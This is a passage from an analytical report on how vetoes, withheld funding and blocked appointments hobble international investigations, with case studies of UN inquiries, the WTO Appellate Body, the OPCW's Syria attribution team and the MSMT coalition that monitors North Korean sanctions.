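Late payment caused a separate problem because a 75-year-old rule made the UN return unspent money to its members. China paid its 2024 dues on 27 December that year, too late for the UN to spend them. Largely for that reason, the UN had to give back $300 million in 2026, nearly a tenth of that year's regular budget. A state could therefore disrupt the UN's work twice with one late payment, first by leaving it short of cash and later through the refund. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended the rule for four years in cases where the UN does not actually hold the unspent money, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a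 fix* (2026). China paid its 2026 dues in full on 1 September.

The UN human rights office received 78% of its approved budget in 2025. By 9 February 2026 it had received 20% of its 2026 budget and expected no more until about April, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, a compilation of official statements. A hiring freeze had already left many posts vacant. The 2026 budget then abolished 117 posts, nearly all of them vacant because of the freeze, so a temporary lack of cash permanently reduced the office's staffing.

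### Inquiries with mandates but no staff

In March 2024 the Human Rights Council asked its commission of inquiry on Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territory for two extra reports, one on settler violence and one on arms transfers to Israel. The reports were estimated to require eight temporary staff and $1,555,700. The commission got no money in 2024. That December, the Fifth Committee approved all eight posts for 2025, with $756,400.

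The commission advertised five of the posts and screened the applicants. Its chair, Navi Pillay, told the Human Rights Council's president in a letter that the UN's cash-saving measures had prevented it from hiring anyone by 6 August 2025 (UN Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory, 2025). The Council had already moved the deadline for both reports from March 2025 to March 2026. By February 2026 the requests had expired without anyone voting against them, and the new budget contained no money for them.

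The inquiry on the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo could not start on time. The Human Rights Council created it at an emergency session in February 2025. In June the UN human rights chief, Türk (2025), listed the inquiry's update and final report first among the work his office could not deliver in 2025 or 2026. In December the inquiry still had no staff, and the office was advertising every post as unfunded. Two months later the office expected the inquiry to work with at most 60% of its planned staff.

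Established investigations lost staff too. Many were working with 30 to 60% of the staff they had planned for, according to Human Rights Watch. The deputy head of the mechanism that gathers evidence on Myanmar warned that it could lose 27 positions, or a third of its staff, and perhaps its whole sexual crimes team (*UN rights work facing 'existential threat' amid targeted cuts*). A new mechanism for Afghanistan asked for 14 posts and received 10.

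### Experts whom a committee will not accept

A Panel of Experts needs one more approval than these inquiries. The Secretariat finds candidates and sends their names to the sanctions committee. Because the committee works by consensus, any of its fifteen members, elected or permanent, can object or place a hold, which leaves a name pending. The Secretary-General makes the appointment only if nobody objects. He appointed the Al-Shabaab panel this way in a letter dated 2 September 2025. Committees do this work in private, so outsiders often can't tell who objected or why.

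Blocked appointments can also affect the budget. In March 2026 the ACABQ recommended funding two support posts for the Iran committee but not yet the panel's experts. Its reasons included slow progress in getting the panel running and the coming review of its mandate in September, according to the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee*. The advice may well have been prudent, but it made the difficulty of appointing experts a reason not to set aside their pay, a month before Russia and China rejected the eight candidates.

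Experts with contracts and salaries still need to reach the place they are investigating. Mali's government revoked the visas of the UN panel on Mali, which then worked from abroad until it closed. A shortage of money can also limit visits. The UN's independent human rights experts normally make two country visits a year, but cost-saving measures have reduced this to one.

### Committees without a chair

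The chair of a sanctions committee calls its meetings, briefs the Security Council and handles requests to add or remove names. Almost all chairs come from the ten elected members. The five incoming and five continuing elected members agree on a list of chairs, which then goes to the five permanent members for approval. Members treat the list as a package, so a dispute over one committee leaves all the others without chairs. The Council aims to reach provisional agreement by 1 October of the year before the chairs start, but it has never met that target, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

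Council members did not agree on the committee chairs for 2025 until 29 May of that year, when Greece took over the North Korea committee. In the next round, the permanent members received the list of proposed chairs by October 2025 but replied only in late December. The United States opposed Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee, apparently because of tensions between the two countries' presidents, and Colombia gave up the post. The dispute over the Iran committee then blocked the whole package. The North Korea committee still had no chair in August 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

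At first, both sides held up the package. Russia and China would not accept a list that included the Iran committee, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States would not accept one without it. In the spring, Colombia suggested that the Iran committee appoint its own chair at a meeting and the Council publish the other names separately. The three Western members dropped their objection to separating the posts. Russia and China were uncomfortable with the plan because it required a meeting of the Iran committee, which they do not recognise. From then on, they bore more of the responsibility for the delay.

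The ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 protested publicly on 19 August, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, responded by criticising the West for keeping outdated sanctions on several countries, including North Korea. Daniel Forti of Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia was retaliating for the return of sanctions on Iran. Nebenzia's response fits that reading, since it did not address whether any of the proposed chairs could do the job.

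While the chairs' posts are vacant, each month's Council president fills in. Between March and June 2026, presidents held seven informal meetings on panel reports and generally processed requests for exemptions and new listings. In May, China presented the North Korea committee's report but declined to circulate the one on Iran. Presidents do little beyond urgent work because they have their own duties and because some members apparently think that running the committees normally would reduce the pressure to agree on chairs.

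As a result, committees could not hear from UN agencies, or from their own experts between reports. The Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict had a backlog of seven country reports from 2025. Even with a chair, a counter-terrorism working group stayed dormant through 2024 and 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing by the Outgoing Chairs of the Security Council’s Subsidiary Bodies* (2025).

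Under one remedy that Security Council Report discusses, each body would have a vice-chair who was staying on the Council and who would take over on 1 January if members had not agreed on a new chair. A permanent member could then delay an appointment without stopping the body's work.

### The WTO Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lost its appeals court, the Appellate Body, without a vote to close it. When one WTO member complains about another's trade measures, a panel rules on the case, and either side can appeal. The Appellate Body had seven seats, and three of its members heard each appeal. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so any of the 166 can block an appointment.

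The United States has blocked all new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body since 2017. The sitting members' terms ran out, and from 11 December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal.

The vacancies also made it possible to block panel rulings. Under WTO rules, a panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, opposes it, so the loser cannot vote it down. But an appeal suspends the report until the Appellate Body decides, which it cannot do without members. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". The drafters had removed the need for consensus to adopt rulings but kept it for appointments. As a result, one member can keep the Appellate Body empty, and any losing government can then block a ruling by appealing. The snapback procedure for Iran had the same weakness, since it restored the sanctions automatically without reinstating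 the experts.

By September 2026 governments had made 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). One came from the United States, which on 24 February 2026 appealed a ruling against its clean-energy tax credits to the empty body and blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By 24 November it had blocked a proposal from 132 members for the 102nd time (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

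People disagree about how much damage this has done. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system is not functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Members have kept bringing cases, with 55 brought by October 2026, and many losing governments choose not to appeal. But Lester wrote in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that governments had appealed most panel reports to an appeals body that could not hear them. Because the loser can still do this, a government that wins is probably in a weaker position in settlement talks.

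In 2020 a group of WTO members, including China and the European Union, agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators as a substitute for the Appellate Body. By September 2026 the arrangement had 62 members and covered 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The United States has not joined, so its disputes can still go unresolved on appeal.

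### Telling obstruction from shortage

The WTO case is easy to classify because the United States openly says that it is blocking appointments and explains why. It argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Inside the UN, a post may be empty because of a hostile government or because of a lack of money.

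The 2025 cuts fell widely, which suggests a general shortage of money. The Congo inquiry looked singled out in June, and the Human Rights Council asked why certain activities were on the list of cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Funding Crisis Threatens Work of Human Rights Council* (2025). But the same list included reports on menstrual hygiene and on the cyberbullying of older people, and the UN's Committee against Torture cancelled a session that year for lack of cash. The human rights office explained that new mandates suffered most because they needed new staff during a hiring freeze.

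The Palestinian case is not strong evidence of targeting, even though the commission has powerful opponents and the approved money was less than half the estimate. The Fifth Committee approved every post, and the lower sum may only reflect that 2024 had already passed. The hiring freeze also applied to other inquiries. A cut to this commission alone, or a refusal to fill its posts after others had resumed hiring, would be better evidence.

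Another test is whether the body could do its work if the stated obstacle were removed. Enough cash would have let the Congo inquiry hire its staff, but it would not have given the Iran panel its experts, because Russia and China had rejected every candidate. A state with a real concern about a candidate can usually say what kind of person it would accept. If it rejects everyone, or gives reasons unrelated to the candidates, it is probably objecting to the panel itself.

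The United States is deliberately withholding its UN dues, and NDTV reported that US officials have spoken openly of putting the organization on a "starvation diet". But the arrears affect every programme the regular budget pays for, including inquiries that the United States might support, so an investigator who loses her job as a result cannot tell whether anyone objected to her work.

### The case for budget control

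Governments that try to cut a monitor's budget usually describe the cuts as oversight, and the argument has some merit. The UN Charter empowers the General Assembly to approve the budget. The 47 members of the Human Rights Council can order an investigation that all 193 UN members must pay for, so the other 146 can fairly claim a say in its cost. Some mandates outlive their usefulness, and a budget committee should sometimes refuse funding.

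If the Assembly refuses to choose among mandates and approves them all, but the cash covers only 78% of the total cost, officials have to decide which investigations go without staff. An open vote in the Fifth Committee would at least show what each government wanted.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Member Countries Should Resist Defunding Human Rights* (2023) argues that the Fifth Committee should allocate money and leave it to other bodies to decide which activities deserve it. That separation is hard to maintain because funding largely determines what an investigator can do. A more workable test is whether the body could still carry out its mandate after the cut. The Afghanistan mechanism can do a good deal with 10 posts instead of 14, but the Russian and Chinese motion would have left 18 resolutions with no funding, which amounts to repealing them. Western governments have tried this too, as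 in 2021, when the United States and some EU countries joined Israel in trying to defund the commission on Israel and Palestine.

Attempts like these need a majority and have so far failed to get one. The same protection exists at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where members can settle disputes over investigators' funding by vote. The oversight argument is much weaker for withheld dues and blocked appointments, because one government can withhold or block without persuading anyone else. A government that thinks the UN spends too much can vote against the budget. ISHR reports that the 2026 budget passed without a vote. In October a single member owed more than 90% of the unpaid regular dues, India's delegate told the Fifth Committee, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Flags UN Financial Crisis As Budget Arrears Hit $1.46 Billion* (2026).

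## Moving an investigation to a body that decides by majority

Governments that lose an investigation to a veto can ask another international organisation to take over the work, choosing one where no single state can block a decision. They have to do five things:

1. Find an organisation whose founding treaty allows it to do the work.
2. Win the vote there, which may take a two-thirds majority.
3. Get the cost into its budget.
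4. Preserve the evidence in a form that courts and other bodies can use.
5. Get the investigators to the places and witnesses they need.

Votes can settle everything on this list except access, which depends on whoever controls the territory.

In November 2017, Russia ended an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. The inquiry's supporters then moved the work to the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention had 193 member states in 2018.

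### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and agreed to hand over its chemical weapons, but reports of attacks continued. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible.

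The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism took up only cases in which the mission had found that chemical use was at least likely. It had no judicial powers and could not compel anyone to hand over information, according to its *Seventh report* (2017). The Guatemalan diplomat Edmond Mulet headed its three-member leadership panel.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for one at Marea in August 2015. In its last report, dated 26 October 2017, it blamed Islamic State for using sulfur mustard at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, and the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed around 100 people.

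The Khan Shaykhun finding rested partly on laboratory work showing that the sarin was very likely made from a precursor chemical in Syria's original stockpile. Experts also thought an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater, and Syrian aircraft had been close to the town at the time. The investigators considered eight scenarios, including a staged attack, and found no proof of staging. But Mulet told the Council that they could not identify the aircraft or confirm which base it had flown from, according to the United Nations' *Government, 'Islamic State' Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*.

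Russia's delegate, Vladimir Safronkov, objected that the investigators had worked remotely and had not looked for sarin at the Shayrat air base when they visited it. Mulet said the base covered about 10 square kilometres and the investigators had little chance of finding traces without knowing where to look. They had stayed away from Khan Shaykhun because it was too dangerous, and someone had already filled the crater with concrete. Kazakhstan, which wanted the Mechanism to continue, also had doubts, because the times victims reached hospital did not match the time of the attack. These gaps left parts of the account uncertain, but they did not provide another explanation for the chemical evidence.

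### Three vetoes in 25 days

| Date in 2017 | Draft by | Extension | Result (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | United States | 12 months | 11–2–2, Russia vetoed |
| 16 November | United States | 12 months | 11–2–2, Russia vetoed |
| 16 November | Bolivia, using a text Russia had withdrawn | 12 months | 4–7–4, too few votes |
| 17 November | Japan | 30 days | 12–2–1, Russia vetoed |

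The October vote came two days before the Mechanism published its report. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked to postpone the vote until 7 November so that members could read the report first, but he lost the procedural vote by 4 to 8, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. His request was not unreasonable, since it would have left about ten days to agree on a renewal. Van Schaack (2020) observes in *Imagining justice for Syria* that Western members had taken to rushing forward drafts they knew Russia would veto, to highlight its support for Syria's government.

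Britain replied that linking the mandate to the report was itself political. If a permanent member can read the findings before deciding whether to renew the mandate, the investigators know that a damaging report may end their jobs, which is a good reason to keep the two decisions separate. Members also remembered 2016, when a late extension had stopped the Mechanism's work for months and many experienced staff had left.

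Russia's later votes make its October argument less convincing. On 17 November, three weeks after receiving the report, it still vetoed a thirty-day extension. Japan had drafted the extension to address Russia's complaints, giving the Secretary-General twenty days to propose changes to the Mechanism's structure and methods. Nebenzia said that he had warned members he could not support a brief technical extension, and that any renewal had to correct "fundamental flaws", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). This suggests that Russia preferred to let the mandate lapse.

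The mandate expired at midnight. In October, Sweden had counted 60 alleged chemical attacks that still needed investigation.

### Winning the vote at the OPCW

The OPCW was an obvious choice because it already had a mission working on Syria and a network of laboratories. Its highest body is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote. Under the Convention, the Conference can decide on "any questions, matters or issues" within the treaty's scope.

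Eleven states, including Britain, France and the United States, asked for a special session (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). More than 64 members approved the request (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). Britain, which led the drafting, had its own reason to want the OPCW to name culprits, because someone had used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury that March.

On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, after rejecting five amendments. The text needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it got 77%. If abstentions had counted, its share would have been 62% and it would have failed. With 82 members in favour, opponents needed 42 votes to block the decision, whereas Russia had needed only its own vote in the Security Council.

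In paragraph 10 of *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the OPCW's Conference told the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The order covered attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely, if the Mechanism had not reported on them. It had no end date, so Russia could end the work only by persuading the Conference to repeal the decision.

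### Getting the money

Opponents could still challenge the budget. In October 2018 the proposed budget for 2019, which included the cost of the new work, went to the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 members. It got 27 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. It fell one vote short because approval requires two-thirds of all members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

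The budget then went to the full Conference in November. Amendments proposed by Iran and Russia all failed, and members passed the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. They also rejected a proposal from China and Russia for a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision.

Van Schaack calls Russian influence "negligible" in the OPCW, the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. This seems too strong, since five opponents and eight abstainers were enough to stop the budget in the Executive Council. But they could only delay it, because the decision passed to a larger body where they were further from a blocking minority.

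### What the new team found

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019, nineteen months after the Mechanism expired. The team had published five reports by January 2026.

| Report | Attack | Weapon | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
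| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The team has attributed six attacks to Assad's forces, the same count the Syrian Network for Human Rights gives. The Mechanism's four bring the total to ten.

The Douma attack killed 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team received credible information that Russian forces shared the air base from which the helicopter had flown. If the team had depended on the Security Council, Russia would have been voting on investigators who had linked its own troops to that base.

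For the Kafr Zeita report, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and simulated over 40,000 trajectories to test how a chlorine cylinder had reached the site. It considered whether someone had placed the cylinder there by hand and faked the casualties. It concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. "Reasonable grounds" is a common standard of proof in international fact-finding, but it is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

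The move to the OPCW did not bring better access. In 2017 the Syrian government had invited the Joint Investigative Mechanism to Damascus and let its technical staff visit Shayrat. It never let the OPCW team in, according to OPCW (2026). One likely reason is that Syria had voted against the decision that set up the team and did not accept that decision as lawful.

The investigators gained access only after Assad fled the country on 8 December 2024. In February 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised full access, and in September Syrian officials gave the team documents for the first time. Security and logistical problems still kept the investigators from visiting Kafr Zeita before they finished, but they judged that a visit nine years after the attack would have added little.

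In May 2026 the OPCW said that dozens of undeclared chemical weapons had been found in Syria, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The discovery supports the Conference's 2018 inference, drawn from the Mechanism's work, that Syria could not have used sarin in 2017 if it had declared and destroyed its whole stockpile.

### Whether the OPCW exceeded its powers

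Russia rejected the June decision at once. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Kalamanov (2018) argued for the Russian delegation that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, and that members could create such a mandate only by amending the Convention. He added that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that assigning blame is an important part of that power.

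An amendment would have given Russia its veto back. Under Article XV of the Convention, an amendment fails if even one member votes against it at the amendment conference. (A simpler procedure exists for technical changes.)

Supporters of the decision replied that attribution was already within the Convention's scope. The treaty requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons. The June decision used the same idea, directing staff to identify perpetrators by reporting information relevant to the weapons' "origin". This stretches the text somewhat, because knowing where a chemical came from does not always show who ordered its use. But the Conference can also review whether members comply with the Convention, which bans the use of chemical weapons. It can hardly judge whether Syria obeyed that ban without asking whether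 Syria carried out the attacks.

Russia's point about coercion is weaker, because the team cannot punish anyone, assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state broke the Convention. But its findings can have consequences. In April 2021, after the team's first report, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW, a penalty the Convention allows members to impose on one another.

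### Evidence for future trials

An investigation can also continue as preparation for criminal cases. On 21 December 2016, while the Joint Investigative Mechanism was still working, the General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a separate mechanism for Syria (resolution 71/248). Its staff collect and analyse evidence of serious crimes by all sides and prepare files for any national or international court with jurisdiction. The June 2018 decision requires the OPCW to share its evidence with them.

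The Human Rights Council created a similar mechanism for Myanmar in September 2018, by 35 votes to 3, with 7 abstentions. Its work covers crimes against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, among others. China voted against creating the mechanism, which would have been enough to block it in the Security Council.

| | Syria mechanism | Myanmar mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | General Assembly | Human Rights Council |
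| Members with a vote | 193 | 47 |
| Main product | Evidence and case files | Evidence and case files |
| Can it prosecute or make arrests? | No | No |
| Can it enter without the government's consent? | No | No |

Both mechanisms can outlast the governments that oppose them. The Syria mechanism submitted its twelfth report to the Assembly in February 2026 (United Nations, *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution*, 2026), more than a year after Assad's fall. But the mechanisms need money from the UN, and their files lead to trials only if a prosecutor takes them up and the police can arrest a suspect.

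Russia objected to the Syria mechanism too. In a February 2017 note to the Secretary-General, it argued that analysing evidence and preparing case files were a prosecutor's work, and that the Assembly could not give a new body powers it did not have itself. The best answer is that the mechanism lacks a prosecutor's power to charge, arrest or summon anyone, and national courts decide for themselves whether to use its files.

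Under the UN Charter, the Assembly also should not make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it. In practice, the two bodies now often work on the same subject at the same time. Security Council Report cites the lawyer Larry Johnson, who notes that the International Court of Justice treated only coercive action as exclusive to the Council.

### Assembly debates after a veto

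The Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, which provides for a debate after every veto, by consensus on 26 April 2022. Liechtenstein led the campaign for it, and 83 states sponsored it, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution also invites the Security Council to send the Assembly a special report at least 72 hours before the debate.

By the end of 2025 the Assembly had held thirteen such debates, four of them on failed renewals. A fifth debate on a failed renewal followed the vetoes on the Iran panel in September 2026.

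| Debate | Mandate | Position on the day | Did the Council renew it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2022 | Syria cross-border aid | Council had revived it nine days earlier | Yes, in January 2023 |
| 19 July 2023 | Syria cross-border aid | Expired nine days earlier | No |
| 11 September 2023 | Mali sanctions and panel | Sanctions expired, panel had 19 days left | No |
| 11 April 2024 | North Korea panel | 19 days left | No |
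| About 1 October 2026 | Iran panel | Expired on 26 September | No |

None of these debates restored a mandate. The debates on Mali and North Korea came early enough for a new resolution, but Russia did not change its position. The rule also does not seem to have made vetoes rarer, since permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Governments may have held back some vetoes to avoid the debate, but there is no way to count those.

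The debates could achieve more if members arrived with a draft resolution. One proposal would give the Assembly a standing working group to prepare a draft after each veto and gather support for it. A UN official told Security Council Report that this might only add bureaucracy to work that interested governments already do themselves.

### Uniting for Peace

An older procedure, Uniting for Peace, lets the Assembly take up a crisis when disagreement among the permanent members has blocked the Council. The Assembly created it in November 1950, during the Korean War. Nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency special session. The Council's vote is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds vote.

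The Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five. It is less necessary now that the Assembly meets throughout the year and can act on a blocked subject in an ordinary session, as it did when it created the Syria mechanism.

An emergency session can still prompt another organisation to act. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine. Six months later the Council of Europe, which had expelled Russia in March 2022, set up the register in The Hague.

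### Binding orders and compulsory access

The Assembly can create an investigative body but cannot give it the Security Council's authority over states. After the veto on Mali, a majority of UN members could have set up a new panel of experts but could not have restored the binding travel ban and asset freeze. Governments could still have imposed their own sanctions, but no other state would have had to apply them.

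In the Syrian chemical weapons case, this loss was smaller than it looks, because supporters of the Joint Investigative Mechanism had already been unable to use the power they gave up. The Council could have punished Syria based on the Mechanism's findings, but Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions in February 2017, nine months before the Mechanism closed.

Access is harder to replace, because the Council can order a state to admit investigators, while the Assembly can only ask. A treaty can require inspections, as the agreements behind the International Atomic Energy Agency's work do, but only in states that have joined it. Even though Syria was a member of the OPCW and had a duty to cooperate, the OPCW's team waited more than five years to enter the country.

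Supporters of the North Korea panel had no comparable organisation to turn to in 2024, because no treaty body was responsible for tracing breaches of the UN sanctions. They could have asked the General Assembly for a new panel, but North Korea and Russia would have been free to ignore its questions. Eleven states instead formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

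## Replacing a UN panel with a coalition of states

Eleven governments announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on 16 October 2024, about five and a half months after the UN panel on North Korea stopped work. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. They said they would monitor and report violations of the UN sanctions, according to the *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024) from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO. The team has no mandate from the Security Council and its founding statement sets no end date, so Russia has no renewal to veto.

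The founding statement does not explain why the eleven states chose a coalition, but the alternatives had clear drawbacks. A new Council resolution would have needed Russia's consent, and Russia wanted an end date for the sanctions in return. The General Assembly could have created a panel by majority vote, perhaps with experts from states that had no stake in the dispute. But that panel would have depended on the UN budget, and by 2025 a hiring freeze was keeping other new UN inquiries from recruiting staff. Research groups could have continued monitoring without a vote, but they lack a government's intelligence. A coalition could use the intelligence its members already had, but it lacked the UN's authority.

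### How the team works

*New monitoring team for violations of UN sanctions on North Korea* (2024), by Australia's Foreign Minister, called the MSMT "member state-led". The eleven governments' steering committee first met in Washington on 19 February 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Steering Committee inaugural meeting joint statement* (2025). The team consists of government officials, and at that meeting it called for more countries to join (Stars and Stripes, 2025). In October 2026 it still had eleven members.

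The team gets its information from its members, private companies, research groups and the press, and publishes its reports on its own website. It usually attributes a government's information to "an MSMT participating state" without saying which one. This protects intelligence sources, but readers cannot judge whether that state has a reason to exaggerate.

### Three reports

The first report, the MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), came out on 29 May 2025 and mainly covered January 2024 to April 2025. Russian ships carried up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 49 shipments in 2024, according to one participating state. According to the report, North Korea also sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles that year, and more than 11,000 troops, while Russia supplied electronic warfare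 equipment and at least one modern air defence vehicle in return.

The ammunition figure is uncertain. The report also cites the Open Source Centre, a research group, which estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The Centre counted only 122 mm and 152 mm munitions, which may explain part of the gap, but its estimate also covers a longer period. The evidence on missiles is better. Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of five missiles in Ukraine and identified all of them as North Korean. One had parts marked "113", which may stand for the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar.

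On 22 October 2025 the team published its second report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), on cyber theft and on North Koreans who do remote IT work under false identities. The team found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 total came from one theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. The 2024 figure includes only thefts that the participating states could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so the true total for that year may be higher. The team traced IT workers to at least eight countries and found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money. In January 2026 the US State Department alleged that North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department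 of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

The MSMT published its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, on 16 September 2026. UN members had until the end of 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory, with limited exceptions. The MSMT estimated that 35,600 to 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. Some were building military drones in Russian factories. The workers earned North Korea an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and the government took 80 to 90% of their wages.

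The headcount and revenue estimates are hard to reconcile. Workers in Russia earn an average of $7,500 a year. If all the workers earned that much, together they would earn about $270 million at the lowest headcount and about $760 million at the highest, both less than the corresponding revenue estimates. Wages in China are generally lower than in Russia. IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may account for part of the difference.

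The UN panel's last report had put the number of workers at more than 100,000 in about 40 countries. The lower count of countries could mean that many countries had sent workers home, or only that the two bodies counted differently.

### Advance notices and enforcement

Before publishing the labour report, the MSMT notified 35 countries, nearly all of those it was about to name, and gave each a chance to respond. That is about twice the 17 countries with current workers, presumably because the report also covers countries that hosted them in the past. The team printed replies that contained new, substantive information or described action the country had taken, so readers may be unable to tell a government that simply denied the claim from one that never answered. The MSMT also offered to publicise later investigations or repatriations, which gives governments a small incentive to cooperate.

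Within weeks, on 12 October, the EU sanctioned three people and four entities, according to RMF24's *UE przedstawiła kolejne sankcje. Poważne konsekwencje dla Rosji i Korei Północnej*. They included the head of Samolet Group, a Russian property developer that employed North Korean workers in Vladivostok, and a shipping company accused of taking Russian oil products to North Korea. Ten European countries outside the EU aligned themselves with the decision, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*. All ten are either candidates for EU membership or part of its single market, so their support is weak evidence of how the rest of the world sees the MSMT.

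Australia also imposed sanctions in October. On 28 October the United States sanctioned ten people and one entity over IT worker schemes, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026). In a joint statement the same day, the eleven governments and the EU said the October sanctions built on the MSMT's reporting, according to News' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026).

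The claim that the coalition's reports change behaviour is plausible but hard to test. The governments that supply the evidence also impose the sanctions, and they could have acted on their own intelligence without publishing anything. Action by a government outside the coalition and its close partners would be better evidence.

### Comparison with the UN panel

| | UN panel | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
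| Membership | Eight experts, including one Chinese and one Russian | Officials of eleven governments, without China or Russia |
| Frequency | 20 reports in 15 years | Three reports in 23 months |
| Breadth | Most of the sanctions in each main report | One broad subject per report |
| Independence | Formally independent experts, some suspected of following their governments | Government officials |
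| Access to other states | Could put questions to any state with a Council mandate | Can ask, but without UN authority |
| Use by governments and banks | Export controls, customs checks, checks on business partners | National and EU sanctions, warnings to employers and payment companies |
| Standing at the UN | Reported to the sanctions committee and the Council | Presents reports at side events |

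The MSMT has published slightly more often than the panel, at about 1.6 reports a year compared with 1.3. But almost eleven months passed between the MSMT's second and third reports, and its reports each cover far fewer subjects than the panel's did. The panel's last report dealt with weapons, oil, shipping and cybercrime. The panel also reported on how the sanctions harmed civilians, and the MSMT has not devoted a report to that subject.

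The most serious loss is probably independence. The Russian and Chinese experts challenged their colleagues' evidence, and 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* argues that this made the findings they did agree on more persuasive. Nobody in the MSMT has an interest in finding mistakes. However, Russia and China cannot keep violations by their own companies out of the MSMT's reports, as they could with public UN reports.

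38 North also warned that members might hold back criticism to protect their trade with China or American talks with Russia about Ukraine. The published reports show little sign of this, since they accuse Russia of breaking the arms embargo and place most of the illegal workers in China. However, outsiders cannot see what information a government chose not to submit.

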